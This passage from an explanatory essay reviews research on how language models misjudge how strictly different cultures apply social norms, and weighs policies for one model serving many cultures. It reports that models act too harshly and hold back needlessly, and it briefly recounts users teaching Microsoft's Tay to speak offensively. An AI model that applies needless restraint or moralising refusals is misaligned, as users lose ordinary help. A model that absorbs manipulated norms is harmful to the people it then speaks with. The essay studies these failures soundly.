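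To test whether the extra spread was accurate, the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. In each country's own language, Claude Opus 4.6's compression went from 0.41 to 0.80, so its estimates were nearly twice as far apart as in English. But for each point of difference between the countries in the survey, the estimates moved 0.41 points in the right direction, compared with 0.40 in English. Nearly all the extra spread was therefore unrelated to the survey differences. Two of the other models did somewhat better, but the improvement was small compared with the uncertainty.

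Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia was a particularly clean test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models identified how the two countries' ratings differed, whether prompted in English or Arabic. This suggests that an Arabic prompt may cue a model to answer for Arabic speakers without helping it distinguish one Arabic-speaking country from another.

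Other changes to the prompt made little difference. The researchers asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society, without mentioning a survey, and in another version they used a scale from 0 to 100. Every model's estimates remained compressed. When they asked GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the survey's respondents, its estimates had a correlation of only .30 with the students' ratings, compared with .28 for the general prompt.

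### When nobody names a country

People who ask a model for advice often don't say where they live. To see what models assume in such cases, Eriksson and colleagues left the society's name out of the prompt. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second.

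The models' default ratings were closer to their estimates for Americans than to Americans' real ratings. Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model, in how closely its real ratings matched the default. A student in Karachi who doesn't mention Pakistan may therefore get an answer that doesn't fit the norms of either Pakistan or the United States.

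### Estimating how norms have changed

The models were also poor at estimating how norms have changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate norms for 26 societies and 120 scenarios, both at present and twenty years earlier. The researchers then compared the difference between the two estimates with the change between the 33-nation survey and the newer one.

Across scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was .46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, .24 for GPT-5, .23 for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for GPT-5.4. Much of this success came from the ten scenarios about headphones, which have become noticeably more common since 2000. Without those scenarios, only Gemini's correlation remained clearly above zero, at .35.

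The models also had difficulty with the direction of change, correctly identifying whether a norm had become stricter or more permissive in 46 to 65 per cent of scenarios. Answering "more permissive" every time would have been right in 56 per cent. Only Gemini did better, and its lead was small enough that it could have been luck. The two surveys also differed in their questions and samples, so some of the measured change that the models failed to estimate may reflect those differences rather than a change in norms.

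### Weaknesses of the comparison

A low correlation between a model's estimates and the survey results can reflect errors in the survey as well as in the model. The comparison appears to include the many respondents who failed the survey's attention checks. Their careless answers could pull some societies' averages towards the middle of the scale more than others', and a model could not predict this effect from knowledge of the cultures, however extensive.

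The correction for sampling noise doesn't remove the effect of careless answers, because it estimates noise by splitting each society's respondents into two halves, and both halves would contain a similar share of careless people. Careless answers could therefore explain part of the low cross-cultural correlations and part of the finding that the models spread their ratings too widely within societies. But they are unlikely to explain everything, because the same respondents rated both kissing and talking, and the models did far better on kissing.

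It is also unclear why the estimates are compressed. The models may contain little information about particular societies, or they may contain more than their answers show when the prompt asks only for a number. Eriksson and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The two models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest cross-cultural correlations. The researchers ran the other two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning. With only four models, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

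Newer models have now surpassed all four. Eriksson and colleagues used some of these, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help write their code and review their drafts, but did not test them on the survey. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4, which came out about seven months after GPT-5, was no better at identifying cultural differences, perhaps because it ran without reasoning.

### Moral values in 48 countries

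Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of people's moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models estimated Western moral values more accurately than non-Western ones, and were especially inaccurate about the Middle East.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people rated statements about six kinds of moral concern, such as care, loyalty and purity, from 1 to 5. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries, such as Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The pattern remained when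 the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models in the local languages.

Compression could produce this pattern. If Nigerians express more moral concern than Canadians, a model that makes the two countries too similar will rate Nigerians too low and Canadians too high. National differences in how people answer surveys could also contribute, because a model might estimate people's values well but miss their tendency to agree with every statement.

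The study also found that the models underestimated concern about purity in most countries. This is compatible with their relative success on vulgar behaviour, which is closely related to purity, because a model can underestimate concern everywhere and still identify the countries where it is strongest. These models are several generations old, so the study is better evidence of where errors are likely than of how large they are today.

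### How people respond to a breach

Estimates of appropriateness cover only half of norm strength. The other half is how people respond to a breach, and models appear to expect too much punishment. To test this, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, adapted 450 scenarios about norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work, from a dataset of everyday social situations. They asked 871 people how family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would respond to each breach, and how they should respond.

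Doing nothing made up 22 per cent of the responses people expected from family and close friends, 38 per cent from acquaintances and 60 per cent from strangers. All six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted sanctions too often. The commercial models predicted doing nothing more often for strangers, but across all six models, predictions still matched people's expectations less closely for strangers than for friends.

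The models also recommended harsher responses than people did. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do, rather than what they would do, the models tended to move from gossip to confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint. Rai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the text in training data may contain more moral outrage than everyday life, since people who let a breach pass seldom write about it.

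The study covers only American society, so it can't show whether models' estimates reflect the fact that people in some countries are more willing to punish. The human ratings it uses for comparison are also noisy, since as few as three people judged each scenario. But the models erred towards harshness, as they did in the 90-society test. If a user asks how others will react to a small lapse, a model may overstate both how bad people will think it was and how strongly they will react.

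### When a norm conflicts with a preference

Models may also treat norms as more binding in some countries than in others when they give advice. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents choices between following a local norm and following a conflicting personal preference. In one scenario, guests at an Indian meal should wait for the host, but one guest would like to start while the food is hot. The researchers built the scenarios mainly from NormAd and a collection of cultural facts from Wikipedia, and used GPT-4o to write the preferences.

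The main test covered five small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4-mini. Their answers varied widely. Mistral almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Llama allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Models set a norm aside more often when the preference concerned health or identity than when it concerned convenience.

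The country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a person's age or gender. The models allowed personal preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and favoured the norm more often in much of Asia and the Middle East. Borah and colleagues note that this pattern loosely resembles the contrast between tight and loose cultures, but warn against treating it as a fact about the countries.

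A model could produce this pattern by applying a region's reputation to every norm. It might then tell a visitor to Japan to follow a custom that most Japanese people treat as optional, and a visitor to Brazil to ignore one that Brazilians take seriously. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the models' choices with how strictly people in each country hold the particular norm.

Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries to make the same kinds of choice. Participants agreed with one another least when judging scenarios set in their own country. The models often matched the majority's choice but were poor at estimating how divided people were, with a correlation of .24 at best.

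## How a single model should act when strictness varies

Language models often misjudge how strictly people in a particular country apply a norm, but a model with users everywhere still has to answer them. One proposal is that a model should adapt to each setting, as a tactful person does. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give this proposal a theoretical basis in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They try to explain how people know what is appropriate, then work out what the explanation means for AI.

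### A theory of appropriateness

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people mostly act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They take in the situation, recall whatever seems relevant and do what would normally come next. In the paper's example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on a table. She will most likely eat the apple. If she recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana instead. If she recalls a rule against eating apples, she will avoid them on other occasions too. But she doesn't need to recall anything to avoid eating a plate, because that knowledge is already part of how she completes patterns.

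Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs, and people can put them into words and recall them when needed. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, and guide people who could not state the rule. In a language model, an explicit norm corresponds to an instruction in the prompt, and an implicit norm to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Strictness is often implicit. A developer can easily write "don't swear" in a prompt, but would struggle to write down how much a particular swear word would bother a particular family at dinner.

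Leibo and colleagues think people more often act as if they had asked three questions than as if they had calculated which option has the highest expected value. The questions are: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? People learn the answers partly from sanctions, including sanctions against someone else. If a man complains to a friend that the prime minister behaved badly, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears the complaint.

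Pattern completion is a plausible account of how people behave, but the evidence for it is indirect. Leibo and colleagues designed it to explain five facts: appropriateness depends on context, the content of norms is largely arbitrary, people usually follow norms without thinking, norms can change quickly, and sanctions sustain them. Rational choice theories can explain many of the same facts, and the main argument for pattern completion is that it is simpler. The advice for AI holds under either kind of theory, because both allow that an act can suit one setting and offend in another.

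### The argument for matching each context

The theory suggests an argument about AI, although Leibo and colleagues do not lay it out in this form:

1. Contexts differ in how strictly people apply norms.
2. A model can tell which context it is in.
3. It can estimate how strict people are there.
4. It should apply norms as strictly as they do.

If all four premises are true, one model used everywhere should be strict in some contexts and relaxed in others.

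There is strong evidence that contexts differ, although the behaviour and the situation usually matter much more than the country. It also matters who the people are. As Leibo and colleagues point out, a man may joke about his own father's faults but take offence when a friend agrees too heartily.

The other three premises are more doubtful.

### Can a model tell which context it is in?

A chatbot usually has much less information about the setting than the user does. The conversation may not show who is writing, why they are asking, or whether one person or a whole meeting will read the answer. Leibo and colleagues think this is why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines, since only bland language is likely to suit an unknown audience.

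The user's language is a weak clue to how strict the local norms are. Someone who writes in English may be in Karachi, Lagos or Bergen, and someone who writes in Arabic may be in Algeria or Saudi Arabia. The models could not distinguish the norms of those last two countries even when the prompt named the country.

Even a model that knew the location could not be sure which norms apply, because people from different groups deal with each other. Suppose a Malaysian engineer in Oslo is writing to a Brazilian client and asks whether she can open with a joke. The norms of three countries, two firms and a profession could all be relevant. The benchmark by Borah and colleagues avoids this difficulty by taking the local norm from the country of the person on the receiving end. That rule is sensible for guests in someone's home, but less so for a video call, where neither side is the host. The other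 person's preferences may be a better guide than their location. In the same study, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini more readily let someone depart from a norm if the person on the receiving end also preferred to ignore it. The engineer may well know whether her client likes jokes, so the model could ask her.

Developers could give models more information. Leibo and colleagues list the user's region, the day's holidays and the kind of app as fairly harmless examples. Their sensitive examples include age, race, other social identities and whether the user is in a library or a casino. A model that uses sensitive details may learn to discriminate, but ignoring them can also be unfair, because people on the margins then have to meet a standard set by outsiders. Human moderators and automated systems flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Software has also given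 high toxicity scores to drag queens' posts because of words that are affectionate within their community.

A user's choice of app can give a model context without exposing anything private. Suppose one language model runs both a technical support app and a comedy writing app. A user who opens the comedy app shows that she expects jokes, but not who will hear them. She may be writing for a late-night club in São Paulo or for her cousin's wedding in Hyderabad, and a joke that works well for one audience could go very badly with the other.

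So a model can often recognise the kind of situation, especially if the user describes it, but will seldom know exactly whose standards apply.

### Can it estimate how strict people are there?

Leibo and colleagues argue that modern models have absorbed a great deal of common sense, so developers mainly need to put the relevant context in the prompt. But naming the context is clearly not always enough. In the tests on 90 societies, models identified cultural differences poorly even when the prompt named the society. A more detailed description, such as a paragraph about someone's office, might work better than a country's name.

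To keep their theory simple, Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a culture and a language will complete familiar patterns in nearly the same way, and that a model trained on enough of the culture's text can stand in for them. But a global model learns from many cultures at once. If the prompt doesn't identify one, the model will presumably complete the pattern most common in its training. This may explain why most models defaulted to their own picture of the United States when the prompt named no society. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether the United States was simply typical of the models' estimates, but it ranked only between 40th and 81st of the 90 societies in closeness to the average of the others.

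Some of a model's strictness also comes from its developers rather than from any culture. Borah and colleagues compared several models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. After tuning, Llama was much more likely to let a personal preference override a norm, while Mistral and DeepSeek were more likely to put the norm first.

People who don't know a place can learn by watching how others react, and Leibo and colleagues propose that models do the same. The signals could include complaints, the emotional tone of replies, conversations users abandon and records of who a forum's moderators have banned. Over time, a community's model could pick up norms that nobody has written down.

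Within one conversation, however, a model sees few sanctions. Suppose a model starts with a 30 per cent chance that a user's group is strict about crude jokes, and then makes one. Users in strict groups object to such jokes 30 per cent of the time, and users in relaxed groups 5 per cent of the time. An objection raises the chance that the group is strict to 72 per cent, while silence lowers it only to 24 per cent. Silence is weak evidence because even people in strict groups let many breaches pass, so the model gets strong evidence only after it has caused offence.

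Pooling reactions from many users would help, but it could also let troublemakers manipulate what the model learns. In 2016, some users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, worked together to teach it to speak offensively. Leibo and colleagues recommend testing whether a system can withstand such an attack, and delaying the use of any new norm until it has passed further checks. A delay seems unlikely to do much harm, since few norms change within weeks. It does not settle which users belong to the same group and should learn from one another's reactions.

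### Should it apply the same standard as the people there?

Even if a model knew exactly how strict people were, the same standard might not apply to the model. In the 33-nation and 90-society surveys, people answered questions about human behaviour, not about what they expect of an AI assistant. Regulars in a Brighton pub may swear at one another but object if the pub's booking assistant swears at them. Conversely, a junior employee in a strict office may not dare to point out the director's spelling mistake, but nobody is offended when software underlines it. The theory allows for such differences, since what is appropriate depends on the answer to "what kind of person am I?"

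A model needs separate standards for the advice it gives and the way it speaks. If a user asks whether she can swear in front of her mother-in-law, the family's norms should shape the advice. Whether the model should swear in its answer depends on what she expects of an assistant.

Enforcing a norm is different from following one. Leibo and colleagues note that models already sanction people in a sense, because users can experience a refusal or a correction as disapproval. This may be acceptable from an artificial teacher whose job includes calming a disruptive class, but it is harder to justify in a general assistant, which has no such role. Leibo and colleagues also imagine a government that requires every model to reprimand impolite users. They find the idea dystopian for a liberal democracy but allow that people in some other societies might see it less negatively.

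A model can also influence people by not objecting. A user might send a companion chatbot an extremist joke to see how it reacts. If the chatbot plays along, he may conclude that such jokes are normal. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that companion chatbots should reflect the norms of wider society as well as the user's preferences, and sometimes point out gently that a remark could hurt people.

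There is also a moral objection to matching local strictness, because a strong norm can be wrong. Leibo and colleagues accept this and give the example of slavery, which many people once considered appropriate. They also cite research showing that women are more often asked to take on work that brings little reward, and more often agree. Suppose a woman asks whether she can stop taking the minutes at every meeting, in a firm where her colleagues would resent it. A good model should warn her about the resentment, because she needs to know the likely consequences, but it should not conclude that she ought to keep taking the minutes.

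The argument for matching local strictness is most convincing for harmless manners, such as how formally to address a client. When a norm burdens or silences someone, a model should still describe accurately how local people react to breaches, but a norm is not right just because people are ready to punish those who break it.

### When to hold back

Since a model will often be unsure how strict people are, it needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Let *p* be the chance that the context is strict about some act, *V* the cost of a breach if it is, and *R* the cost of needless restraint if it isn't. Going ahead has an expected cost of *pV*, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Holding back is better when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as:

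*p* > *R*/(*R* + *V*)

Suppose a user wants a livelier wedding toast, and the model could add a crude joke. If offending the guests would be four times as bad as giving a slightly dull speech, then *V* = 4*R* and the threshold is 20 per cent. The model should leave the joke out if the chance that the guests are strict about crude jokes is higher than that, even if they would probably enjoy it.

This calculation resembles the rational procedure that Leibo and colleagues contrast with appropriateness. They accept that procedure as a practice people learn to use where it is suitable, and it seems suitable for setting a policy for millions of conversations.

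The threshold depends on the act, so a model that treats all contexts as alike can make two opposite mistakes. If one group in ten is strict in country A and five in ten are in country B, a model that has equally many users in each and cannot tell the countries apart would use the average chance of 0.3 for both. The table compares the crude joke with a milder risk, calling a new client by her first name, for which *V* is only 1.5*R* and the threshold is 0.4. Losses are in units of *R*.

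| Act | Country | Chance that the group is strict | Cost of going ahead | Cost of holding back | Better choice | Choice if *p* = 0.3 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude joke | A | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Go ahead | Hold back |
| Crude joke | B | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Hold back | Hold back |
| First name | A | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.90 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| First name | B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Hold back | Go ahead |

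The model is too cautious about jokes in A and too familiar with clients in B. When behaviour comes in degrees, one choice can produce both mistakes. If the model writes every email in the same moderately formal style, they will seem stiff to most groups in A and too casual to many in B. A model that is harsher than people everywhere, as the four models in the 90-society test were on average, will tend to overestimate *p* and hold back when it should not.

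Restraint can also cause offence. Leibo and colleagues quote a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about a woman called Martha, whose flight home is cancelled. In Dallas, she calls an old college friend without a second thought and stays the night. If it had happened in Tokyo, she would have hesitated to call Kisho, a Japanese friend from her student days, because she wouldn't know how he would take it. An unexpected call might burden him with a duty to host her, but he might also feel slighted if he learned that she had been in Tokyo and had not called. Not calling could itself be a breach, so *R* has to include any offence that restraint causes.

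Martha cannot easily find out what Kisho would prefer, but a model can often ask the user. If the loss from asking is a tenth of *R* and the user knows the answer, then for the crude joke, asking is better than guessing whenever *p* is between 0.025 and 0.9. That range covers most cases of real doubt. Asking helps less if the model does it so often that people lose patience. It also helps less if the user is new to the group and doesn't know the answer, but the model can then give conditional advice, such as to keep the joke for the evening party if grandparents will be at the lunch.

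### Five policies for one model

The simplest policy is to apply the strictest standard everywhere. This makes sense when a breach would be extremely bad and the audience is mixed, as with an automatic announcement to passengers from 50 countries. If a breach is 99 times as bad as needless restraint, the model should hold back whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. For everyday manners, the policy is too strict. In a million conversations where *p* is 0.05 and *V* is 4*R*, always holding back causes a total harm of 950,000*R*, compared with 200,000*R* for never holding back.

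There may also be no strictest standard. Leibo and colleagues note that smiling at a stranger may seem warm in one society and rude or flirtatious in another. No policy on smiling satisfies the strictest people in both.

A second policy is to follow a worldwide consensus. It works best when the user has given no hint of where they are, since people around the world largely agree about which everyday acts are out of place. But Leibo and colleagues warn that a single standard for everyone may please nobody. They draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that people feel breaches of rules specific to their own culture as strongly as breaches of rules that everyone shares. A worldwide consensus would leave out the rules specific to each culture.

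Research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect people's differing values, offers ways to find consensus. Leibo and colleagues describe a study in which people played a small economic game and voted on how to redistribute money. An AI system trained on simulated votes then found a policy that won a majority among new players. In another study, a language model drafted statements of a group's shared view and revised them after criticism from members. Both methods could help a group choose a rule for its assistant. But a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, so a majority who slightly prefer crude jokes could outvote a minority who find them appalling.

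A model can also avoid choosing a single standard. Leibo and colleagues summarise a 2024 paper by Sorensen and co-workers, which distinguishes several kinds of pluralism. In Overton pluralism, a model presents a range of acceptable views. This suits advice about norms, since a user can learn that his aunts may mind the joke and his cousins won't, and then decide for himself. In distributional pluralism, a model's answers vary in the same proportions as people's views. This is useful for simulating a population but bad for advising one person. For example, if *p* is 0.3 and *V* is 4*R*, always leaving out the joke has an expected loss of 0.7*R*, while leaving it out for a random 30 per cent of users has an expected loss of 1.05*R*.

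Local matching is the policy that follows most directly from the theory. The model estimates how strict people are in the user's context and behaves accordingly. This works best when the user describes the people involved, or when models can accurately estimate how people view the act across cultures, as with kissing in public. The main objection is that a wrong estimate can be worse than none.

Suppose half the users are in A and half in B. If the model never tells the crude joke, the average loss is 0.70*R*. If it knew each user's country and told the joke only in A, the loss would fall to 0.45*R*. A model that acts on a guess about the country does better than one that always holds back only if it guesses right more than 75 per cent of the time. GPT-5's estimated success at picking the stricter of two societies was below that even for kissing (71 per cent). That is a slightly different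 task, but it suggests that a country's name alone should seldom change the model's behaviour. A model with accurate probabilities would keep holding back after a weak clue, because *p* would still be above 0.2.

A fourth policy is to leave the choice to users and to operators, the businesses that build products on a model. Sorensen calls a model "steerable" if users can adapt it to their own perspective. The policy works well because it uses information that the model lacks. The owner of a comedy app knows that swearing is part of the product, and a user knows whether her boss is easily offended.

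AI companies' published rules mostly take this approach. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets outer limits, lets operators adjust the defaults within them, and lets users adjust whatever operators leave open, for example by asking for crude language. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also rank the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Their lowest level consists of guidelines that a model can set aside when the context implies it should, even if nobody has asked.

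The constitution also recommends that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions. This guidance is about harm rather than manners, but it resembles the rule for holding back because the threshold for refusing also depends on the stakes.

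Settings have two weaknesses. Many people will probably never change them, so the developer still has to choose a default. Users' preferences can also differ from the norms of the people they deal with. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who programs an assistant to use racist slurs in private. Once the assistant speaks to other people, what is appropriate depends on the norms of that wider group. A user can therefore use a setting to choose how a model talks to them, but that doesn't make the same language acceptable when the model talks to others.

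Leibo and colleagues favour a fifth policy, which is to have separate models for different communities. A company would supply a base model with basic safety and legal safeguards, and communities and app developers would train copies of it on their own norms. A religious app developer and a secular one could both build comedy assistants from the same base. This suits a stable community whose norms are hard to put into words, such as a drag performers' forum where insults are a sign of affection. It would also reduce the need for sensitive data, because people would reveal their context by choosing a community.

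One objection is that some communities have terrible norms. Leibo and colleagues mention that an extremist social network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They think deciding when a company should prevent such uses will be very difficult and will depend on the case and the law. Another problem is practical. Everyone in a forum benefits from a well-trained chatbot, but correcting it takes effort, so each member would rather leave the work to others. The few who do it may be unusually strict, and the model would then learn their standard instead of the group's.

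People can leave a community whose model they dislike, which gives communities some reason to train their models well. But leaving is hard for someone whose friends are all there. Mixed groups also remain a problem within each community, since a forum's members may come from 30 countries and disagree about swearing.

A single model should probably combine several of these policies. It should use whatever the user or operator has said about the people involved, and ask when a mistake would have serious consequences. Without such information, it should start from the worldwide consensus and adjust for a country only as far as reliable evidence supports. It should also use separate standards for its advice and for its own manners. Suppose the student in Karachi asks whether to go back and apologise for swearing in the library. The model could tell him that people nearly everywhere disapprove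 of swearing in a library, that it can't tell how much this librarian minded, and that a brief apology is probably worthwhile if he often studies there.
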